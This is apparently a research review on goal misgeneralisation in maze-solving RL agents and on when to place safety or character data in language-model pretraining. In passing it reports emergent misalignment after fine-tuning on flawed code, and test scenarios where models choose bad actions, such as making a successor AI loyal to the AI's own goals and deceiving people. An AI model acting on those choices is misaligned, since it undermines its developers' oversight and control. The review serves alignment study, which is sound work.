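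Langosco and colleagues also ran a forced-choice test between colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Because both cues were present throughout training, this is evidence that colour was more salient than shape, but it doesn't test whether the order in which cues are learned matters.

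### Two goals in sequence

Brown and Young varied the order directly, so their experiment is the closest test so far of the argument that a learner can fix on the wrong target early. Their mazes are 8 × 8 grids in which each cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent sees the maze as a picture and moves one cell at a time. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other move.

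The goal is a black, red or blue object in the shape of a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which gives 12 possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of these 12 agents for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 two-stage agents and 108 in all. They left out blue in the second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the picture, so results for the two colours should mirror each other. To fit their model, they added 190 agents from training sequences that included distractors, for a total of 298. Distractors are objects that give no reward.

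Each test maze contained two objects. Adding green and two more shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which make 276 pairs. Both stages have the same length, which controls for dose. All the agents trained with the same learning rate, so larger early steps can't explain an advantage for the first goal, and recency would favour the second.

An agent trained with one object per maze has no particular reason to choose consistently between two. To find out whether these agents did, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. If two objects have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted share of choices that go to A is

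$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points corresponds to 91%. Such scores can't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, where the agent reached the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart, the predictions were right for 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

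### Persistence and inhibition

To see which features an agent preferred, Brown and Young averaged its scores over all objects with a given shape or colour. After a single stage of training, shape generally mattered more than colour, but the balance depended on the particular features. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond had a strong preference for red things and only a weak one for diamonds. The yellow-gem result comes from a different network and one particular pair of objects, so it contradicts these findings less than it seems to.

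Agents kept values from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross, and it had also come to value crosses. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in matched agents whose first goal had a different feature instead.

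When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. After a red diamond, training on a red cross mainly strengthened the agent's preference for red, and it valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. In the training curves, performance often fell at the start of the second stage and then recovered quickly, but in some runs it hardly fell, because the agent already pursued one of the new goal's features. This suggests that the agent learned little about the shape because heading for anything red already took it to most red crosses, which left little error to learn from, as in gradient starvation. Brown and Young also compare this to blocking in animal learning, where an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a sound added to the light.

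The order of the two goals had a clear effect only when the goals shared a feature. In those cases, agents often valued crosses much less when the cross was part of the second goal than when it was part of the first.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these results with a small model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, $w$, and simulates how training changes them. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. If $\phi$ marks the features an object has, its value is

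$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

and the agent reaches it, when it is the only object in the maze, with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$. The matrix $S$ contains the saliences. Its diagonal sets how readily the agent learns to value each feature, and the other entries allow training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another. The researchers fitted 57 numbers in total, including $S$, and used the same ones for every agent.

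Each stage of simulated training raises the value of the current goal until it reaches a target, $1/\tau$. The target is finite because the model also rewards some randomness, whose weight is $\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ of 0.698 gives a target of about 1.43, at which the agent reaches its goal 81% of the time. If training starts from $w_0$ and continues until the value settles, the result is

$$w = w_0 + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\|S^{\top}\phi\|^2}\; S^{\top}\phi$$

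The numerator is the gap between the goal's current value and the target. The formula is a projection that moves $w$ by the shortest route to a point where the goal has the target value. Earlier values persist because the second stage can reach its target without removing them.

If training on one feature never affects another, $S$ has only its diagonal entries $s_f$. Each of the goal's features then gains a fixed share of the gap:

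$$\Delta v_f = \frac{s_f^2}{\sum_{k \in \text{goal}} s_k^2}\left(\tau^{-1} - v_{\text{goal}}\right)$$

In an example with made-up numbers, shapes have a salience of 2, colours have a salience of 1, the target value is 1 and all values start at zero. The squared saliences are 4 and 1, so the shape gets four fifths of any gap between the current value and the target, and the colour gets one fifth. After training on a red cross, "cross" has a value of 0.8 and "red" has a value of 0.2. A red ring therefore has a value of 0.2 before the agent has trained on one, which leaves a gap of 0.8. Training on it adds 0.64 to "ring" and 0.16 to "red".

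| Training | Cross | Red | Ring | Red cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Red ring only | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The agent that trained on the red cross first values it more than the red ring, its latest goal. The second stage increased the value of "red", which also belongs to the old goal, but did not change the value of "cross" because the mazes no longer contained any crosses. An agent trained in the opposite order prefers the red ring. If the second goal had been a black ring, its value would have started at zero, and both goals would have ended up worth exactly 1 in either order.

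The example agrees in direction with the measured effects: early values persist, a shared feature gains, the new feature gains less than it would alone, and order matters only where the goals overlap. The predicted effect is small, though. With a lead of 0.16, the agent chooses its first goal in 54% of the episodes in which it reaches either object, and the order effect $O$, the difference between agents trained in the two orders, is 8 percentage points.

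The fitted saliences give a larger order effect. The fitted values corresponding to the squares 4 and 1 are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Training on rings also lowers the value of crosses somewhat. With all the fitted numbers, the projection formula predicts, without measured choices, that an agent trained on the red cross and then the red ring will choose the red cross in about 68% of decided episodes, and an agent trained in the reverse order in about 39%. The predicted order effect is therefore 29 points, with almost no general advantage for either goal.

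### How much depends on order

Brown and Young also fitted a version of the model that receives both goals at once, and another that receives only the last, to test whether the order of the goals was needed to explain the agents' preferences. They scored each version by the KL divergence between its predicted choices and the observed ones, where lower is better.

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
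|---|---|---|
| Goals in their true order | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Both goals at once | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last goal only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

A model given the goals an agent trained on, but not their order, achieves 99% of the full model's improvement over assuming equal chances, while the model given only the last goal achieves 76%. So the first goal clearly matters, but the fact that it came first adds little on average. An agent can keep an early goal simply because it trained on it, even if the early stage was not a sensitive period.

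The average probably understates the effect of order in the cases where the theory predicts one, because only 40 of the 108 agents in the main analysis had two goals with exactly one feature in common. The table's last column is a fairer comparison, because an order-blind model fitted directly to two-stage agents can adjust its saliences to make up for some of what it leaves out. The first two models are the same when there is only one stage, so fitting them to single-stage agents should give them nearly the same values. On two-stage agents they then differ only in how they treat the stages, and the model that accounts for order has an 8% lower error.

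It is not yet known whether an early goal would survive correction. In the main analysis, the mazes of the second stage contained only the new goal. An agent that still preferred blue diamonds never encountered one, so the preference did not reduce its reward and training did not act against it. The persistence is therefore evidence of attachment, but not yet of a trapped prior. The missing test would put the old goal in the maze as a distractor and reward only the new one. The model predicts that the features found only in the distractor would lose value, because reaching it instead of the goal lowers the expected reward. When fitted to agents trained without distractors, the model predicted those trained with them fairly well, with an error of 0.154. This gives some reason to expect an old goal to fade, although the comparison pools many kinds of distractor.

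Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so chance differences between runs could affect any single comparison. They argue that the many related combinations of goals partly make up for this. They used one type of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages, and they assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. An agent could instead learn to value red crosses in particular, without valuing red or crosses separately. They also note that much longer training might weaken the influence of both salience and earlier goals.

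### Training on levels where the proxy fails

If an agent keeps a wrong goal because nothing in training counts against it, the obvious remedy is to find situations that do. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, have an adversary look for them. The adversary is a program that selects training levels on which the agent does much worse than it could. This shortfall is the agent's regret. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected total reward of an agent with behaviour $\pi$ on level $\theta$, the regret is

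$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, so correcting this behavior would add at most 0.01 to its average reward in ordinary training. Its regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it isn't. An adversary that picks levels with high regret would therefore put the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse could no longer do well by running to the corner.

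Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the proxy fails in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the training levels, then training would accept at least one behaviour that pursues the proxy on every level. By contrast, a behaviour whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible also earns an average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mixture of the available levels. The first result shows only that misgeneralisation is possible, because it doesn't establish which behaviour a network will learn. The second assumes an ideal adversary and an agent that can see the whole level.

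The experiments used two imperfect adversaries. The first stored levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. The second, ACCEL, also made slightly altered copies of those levels, for instance by moving a wall. The best possible score on a level is usually unknown, so both adversaries estimated regret from the highest score the agent had achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also ran both with the true best score, which they could calculate because the mazes were small.

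The researchers tested three tasks modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues and varied the share of training levels on which the proxy fails. In one task the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the proxy had to fail on about 10% of levels for the mice to look for the cheese instead of the corner, and on about 1% for them to ignore the dish. At 1%, every adversarial method succeeded in the corner task. ACCEL with the true best scores worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

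When the share was exactly zero, the adversaries had nothing to find, but ACCEL still worked once the researchers let its edits move the cheese. Its success therefore depended on someone giving it the means to create the right kind of level, even if nobody specified the proxy.

In the third task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The mouse earns rewards by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that had learned to value keys wasted time collecting them. With so few chests, the agent rarely achieved a high score by luck, so the estimate of the best possible score stayed too low and the mouse's poor performance was not counted as regret. ACCEL's greater freedom to copy levels then seems to have made the problem worse. The problem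 disappeared when regret was calculated from the true best scores.

Choosing the levels with the lowest reward, instead of the highest regret, failed badly. In the corner task, for most of the training mixtures, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's store were impossible to solve. Agents can't earn any reward on such levels, so they can't learn from them. Choosing levels with high regret avoids this problem because regret is zero when even the best behaviour earns nothing.

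In the dish task, where the proxy failed in one training level in a thousand, the researchers continued ordinary training past its usual 200 million steps, and the agents gradually stopped misgeneralising. Even rare counterexamples therefore eventually corrected the early proxy. When counterexamples were rarer still, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

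The researchers also varied how conspicuous the dish was. In the main experiments, six channels of the agent's input showed the dish's position and only one showed the cheese's. With one channel each, all methods did fairly well even when counterexamples were rare. Adding channels for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the adversarial methods. The agents therefore preferred the proxy in large part because it was conspicuous, and this mattered less when the two goals often conflicted during training.

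Adversarial runs took about twice as long, and some of the resulting agents still had blind spots, positions in the maze where they failed to find the cheese. The method also requires the reward to be correct on unusual levels, which a developer may not have thought about. If the reward is wrong there too, the adversary will train the agent towards the wrong goal more efficiently.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the adversary from the start of training, so their agents never trained for a full stage on one goal before the correction began. For agents like those of Brown and Young, an adversary introduced in the second stage should quickly find levels where the old and new goals conflict, as long as the agents still prefer the old goal.

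## Safety and character data placed early or late in pretraining

Developers usually wait until after pretraining to teach a language model to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning can undo much of this training, even when the new examples are harmless. Brown and Young's maze agents kept values from their first goal through a second stage of training, which suggests that safety training might last longer if it began earlier. In 2026, several groups pretrained language models from scratch to test this idea, and they disagree about the best time to begin.

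### Safety data from different starting points

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model received safety data from the start. Two others trained only on safe text at first and received the safety data after 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

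To make the safety data, another language model rewrote harmful web pages to explain why the behaviour in them was dangerous, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one set of runs, the researchers also inserted a special tag at about one position in twenty in harmful text, so that models learned to predict the tag when a text was turning harmful. SafeBeam, a safety-aware decoding method, extends ten possible answers in parallel and discards the half in which the model predicts the tag is most likely to come next. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the ten most likely.

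The main measure was how often a model complied with harmful requests. Under ordinary decoding, the safest models began receiving safety data after 20% or 60% of the tokens. This was true both right after pretraining and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. Before instruction tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. With SafeBeam, models that received safety data from the start (0%) were the safest, probably because they had the longest time to learn what the tag means.

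Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. Under ordinary decoding, the best start was earlier than before fine-tuning, at about 20% according to the main text and at 0% or 20% according to a figure caption. They suggest that safety data may integrate more deeply, and be harder to remove, once a model has a stable grasp of language. If so, a start at 60% should have held up at least as well as one at 20%, but it held up less well.

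The researchers also fitted linear probes to tell safe from harmful text, using 500 examples of each. The probes worked better the earlier the safety data began. Timing made a slight difference without the tag and a much larger one with it. However, the model whose probe worked best was not the safest under ordinary decoding.

Starting earlier also means training on more safety data, because the data stayed in the mixture until the end of training. The models that started at 0%, 20% and 60% had it in the mixture for 600 billion, 480 billion and 240 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not simply rise with the amount, but an intermediate amount could still be best, in which case timing would not matter. The extra data also taught the models things other than safety. On the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, the model that started at 0% scored 12.7%, compared with 5.8%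 for the one that started at 60%.

### Text about well-behaved AI

Web text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model behave the same way. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and asked them 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current AI's own goals.

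On questions based on articles and podcasts, a base model (one not trained as an assistant) chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text about well-behaved AI systems lowered this to 9%, while adding as much text about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. These figures probably overstate the general effect, because the researchers had generated thousands of documents around each question. They generated none for another 1,503 questions based on textbooks. On these, the text about well-behaved systems still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but the text about badly behaved ones had no effect.

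All the models then went through the same assistant training, first on about four billion tokens of conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, when both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%.

Tice and colleagues inserted the synthetic text throughout the run, only in the last 9% of base training, or only in an extra stage of one billion tokens at the end. The paper calls this extra stage the final 1%, although it is closer to 0.2% of the run. In the base models, later insertion had a larger effect, whether the examples were good or bad. The trend was less clear after assistant training. The model that had received good examples throughout the run chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, and the one that had received them only in the extra stage did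 so 15.2% of the time. The researchers trained each model only once, so this two-point gap could be chance.

The comparison favours insertion throughout, which used eleven times as much synthetic text as either late version. Late text was therefore far more effective per token. But this could be because it was more recent or more concentrated, since synthetic text made up half of the extra stage and only about 1% of the run when inserted throughout. The late versions also lost less general ability, each averaging 0.47 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.45 for insertion throughout and 0.49 for the ordinary model.

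The bad examples show that an early signal does not have to determine the outcome. Before assistant training, the model that had received them throughout chose the bad action more often than the ordinary model, but afterwards it did so less often. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. When they inserted bad examples at other times, however, some of the increase in bad actions survived post-training.

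### A character from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution, a list of values that the assistant should hold, and had a language model comment on about a tenth of the pretraining documents from the assistant's point of view. They added these comments, which they call reflections, to the pretraining text. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and began with a special token that later also marked the start of the assistant's answers in conversations.

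The larger models had three billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, of which the reflections made up about 0.5%. One model received the reflections throughout pretraining, and another received the same reflections only in the cooldown, the final stage, when the learning rate falls. All the models then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant expresses the same values.

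Minder and colleagues tested whether the models would choose the one answer out of four that complied with the constitution. They also gave them moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, some of which included a risky option such as deceiving people. Reflections throughout pretraining improved both results, while reflections in the cooldown made little difference to either. The model with reflections throughout scored about 19 percentage points higher than the cooldown model on the dilemmas and about 14 points higher on the harder constitution questions. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the ordinary and cooldown models ranked learning and creativity highest.

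Timing mattered less for refusing harmful requests. The model trained with reflections in the cooldown refused at least as reliably as the one trained with reflections throughout, and both refused more reliably than the ordinary model.

In smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap was about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the harder constitution questions. The advantage of early reflections may therefore grow with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the number of parameters and the amount of text increased together.

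Unlike Tice and colleagues, Minder and colleagues matched the amount of training text. The loss was computed on exactly the same tokens for the model with reflections throughout and the model with reflections in the cooldown. But the cooldown model learned from the reflections while the learning rate was falling, so they may have changed its weights less. It also learned from them separately from the documents. To keep the amount of training equal, the researchers showed the annotated documents again in the cooldown but computed the loss only on the reflections.

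An experiment on the smaller models suggests that this separation could matter. Minder and colleagues inserted reflections from the start but excluded the harmful documents around them from the loss. On the constitution questions, this model did hardly better than one without reflections. The comparison is imperfect because the cooldown model had learned from those documents earlier. Still, some of the apparent benefit of an early start may come from learning a document and the assistant's opinion of it together.

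### What later training has to supply

The early reflections improved choices in the dilemmas only if later training matched them. When Minder and colleagues replaced the assistant's answers in the conversations with ordinary answers to the same questions, choices did not improve. They call the link between the assistant and the character in the pretraining text "persona binding".

They also removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, and repeated this for five articles. The model with reflections throughout still cited those articles, on average 21% as often as when it had trained on all the conversations. An ordinary model never cited them, so something from pretraining had carried over into the assistant's behaviour. The cooldown model would have been a more useful comparison for timing, since it had also read about the articles before it saw any conversations.

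This dependence on later training fits the persona selection model, which Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic proposed in February 2026. Pretraining text comes from many speakers, and it is easier to predict what a speaker will say next if you know what they are like. According to the model, a network therefore learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and training it as an assistant then selects and blends these characters rather than creating a new one.

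The idea could also explain emergent misalignment, the best-known example of a small amount of late training that changes behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that they had fine-tuned well-behaved models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws. The models then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Malicious people are more likely than helpful ones to write such code, so the examples may shift the model towards a malicious character, who would also give bad advice about other things.

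A simplified version of the argument treats the model as weighing two characters by their odds. After $n$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}{P(\text{helpful} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{malicious})}{P(x_i \mid \text{helpful})}$$

where the first fraction on the right comes from earlier training. Suppose it is 1 to 1,000, and each piece of flawed code is 1.1 times as likely to come from the malicious character. The odds are then even after 73 examples. If early training had made the helpful character a thousand times more likely still, it would take 145 examples. Even a very strong early preference would only double the amount of bad data needed to overcome it.

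Real networks do not update their weights by this formula, but it would explain why Tice and colleagues' good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment. The same models, however, kept their advantage when fine-tuned on harmless data to improve their abilities. Harmless data may favour neither character, whereas the flawed code favours the malicious one.

The formula has an exception when a character has a probability of exactly zero after pretraining, because no later example can then select it. Minder and colleagues similarly conclude that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining. Emergent misalignment doesn't contradict this, because web text contains many malicious characters. But post-training in their experiments consisted only of imitating example conversations, without reinforcement learning, so their conclusion is broader than their evidence.

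### Resistance to later fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues also trained their finished assistants further on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models then did worse on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, but those with reflections throughout pretraining kept their lead. They had no such advantage in refusing harmful requests. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. When the researchers instead mixed 3,000 of the earlier safety examples into the chemistry training, the share was about 2% for every model, however early its safety training had begun, and most of the decline on the constitution questions and dilemmas disappeared too.

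The clearest evidence that data can have a longer-lasting effect when it is introduced earlier comes from text unrelated to safety. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* describes a test in which 135-million-parameter models each trained exactly once on a fixed amount of text about music. The researchers mixed some of this text into pretraining on web text, kept the rest for a separate stage afterwards, and then trained every model on chemistry. Moving more of the music text into pretraining made the models worse at predicting music text right after the separate stage, but better after the chemistry training.

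Every model was trained on the same amount of music text, so the amount can't explain why some forgot less. Recency can't explain it either, because the models that forgot less got more of their music text early, long before training on chemistry began.

The researchers explain this with a two-layer linear network. As in the simplified model of two competing pathways, a feature's growth depends on its current strength, so a feature with zero strength can't start to grow. A network without music-specific features has to learn music by changing features that other text also activates, and later training on chemistry changes those features again. A network that developed music features during pretraining can use them afterwards, and training on chemistry doesn't change them because chemistry text doesn't activate them. Weights in real networks are seldom exactly zero, so learning new features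 late should be slow rather than impossible.

The experiment compared music text mixed into web text with music text on its own, so the benefit might come from the mixing rather than the early timing. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti and colleagues, 2026), in which the Datology AI team mixed specialised text into pretraining and then fine-tuned on it, makes this a serious possibility. Mixing in a 300-million-token set of music text from the start of pretraining worked well, and it reduced both overfitting and the loss of general knowledge during fine-tuning.

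With a set of only 30 million tokens, adding the music text at a rate of 1% to the last 20 billion of 200 billion pretraining tokens gave a lower loss after fine-tuning than adding it from the start at any rate tested. One of those rates, 0.1%, gave the model the same 200 million tokens of music text over the whole run, or about seven passes through the set, so late mixing did better even when the total amount was equal.

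The model had also seen the late text more recently, and Baek and colleagues did not follow the fine-tuning with training on another subject, so the effects of early mixing might still have lasted longer. But the result goes against the paper's general advice to include specialised text as early as possible.

### Early data or data throughout

The safety studies disagree less than they seem to, because they varied different things.

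| Study | When models received the added data | Amount | Best timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | From 0%, 20% or 60% of training until the end | More with an earlier start | 20% or 60% with ordinary decoding, about 20% after harmless fine-tuning, 0% with SafeBeam |
| Tice and colleagues | Throughout, in the last 9%, or in a short extra stage | 5.5, 0.5 and 0.5 billion tokens | The extra stage for base models, throughout by a small margin after post-training |
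| Minder and colleagues | Throughout or in the cooldown | 2.7 billion tokens each | Throughout for values, the cooldown by a small margin for refusals |

None of the studies includes a model that received safety data only early in training. They compare models that received it throughout training, or from some point onwards, with models that received it only near the end. A model that receives reflections throughout pretraining also receives them in the cooldown, so its advantage might come from the middle of training, or from encountering the reflections alongside a wider range of documents. These comparisons can help a developer choose a training recipe, but they don't establish a sensitive period at the start.

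Minder and colleagues found that timing mattered for values but not for refusals. Refusing a harmful request is a fairly uniform response that a model can learn from relatively few examples. When they varied the share of safety conversations in the assistant training, refusals improved sharply with the first few per cent and only modestly beyond 5%. Choosing between truthfulness and care in an unfamiliar dilemma may require values learned in many contexts, which would explain why timing mattered more for them.

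It doesn't fully explain why late text worked so well for Tice and colleagues, who also tested choices in dilemmas. Their documents described AI systems in situations much like those in the test, whereas the reflections commented on ordinary web pages. Late text about how an AI behaves in a given kind of situation may be enough to change a model's answers to questions about that situation. Running both sets of questions on both groups' models would test this with little compute.

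### A test with equal dose and recency

Giving every model the same amount of safety data is easy, but making the data equally recent is harder. If all runs have the same length, safety data from the beginning are older by the end than safety data from the middle. Varying the run length solves this, because every model can then train for equally long after its safety data stop.

Researchers could train one ordinary model at a constant learning rate and save copies at the start, after 200 billion tokens and after 400 billion. Each copy would then train on 50 billion tokens of which a tenth were safety data, followed by 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. If $s$ is the starting point, $w$ the length of the safety stage and $r$ the length of the ordinary stage after it, the effect is

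$$E(s) = m_{\text{ordinary}}(s + w + r) - m_{\text{safety}}(s + w + r)$$

where $m$ is the rate of bad choices. The comparison is always with the ordinary model after the same total amount of training, so general improvement over a longer run does not count as an effect of the safety data. If $E(0)$ were clearly larger than $E(200)$ and $E(400)$, that would be evidence of an early sensitive period. If the largest value were $E(200)$, it would support the idea that a model should learn some language first.

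Because the copies share most of their training, the whole experiment needs about a trillion tokens. Sam and colleagues trained on 600 billion tokens per run, using 32 processors for six or seven days, so the experiment would take less compute than two of their runs. Repeating it with different random starting weights would take more. The experiment should also vary $r$, because 100 billion tokens may change an older network less than a younger one. Another copy could receive the same five billion tokens of safety data over a much longer stretch of training, which would separate the effect of timing from the effect of spreading the data out.

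Each model would then go through the same assistant training and harmless fine-tuning, with a test after each stage. An advantage from early placement that appeared only after fine-tuning would match the results with music and chemistry.

A test of attachment needs two characters whose values conflict, such as one that puts truthfulness above care for others and one that does the reverse. Two groups of models would train on the characters' reflections in opposite orders, as in the order-swap test for goals, followed by assistant training that favours neither character. If both groups then made choices that matched the character they learned from first, the earlier character would have had more influence even though the other was more recent.
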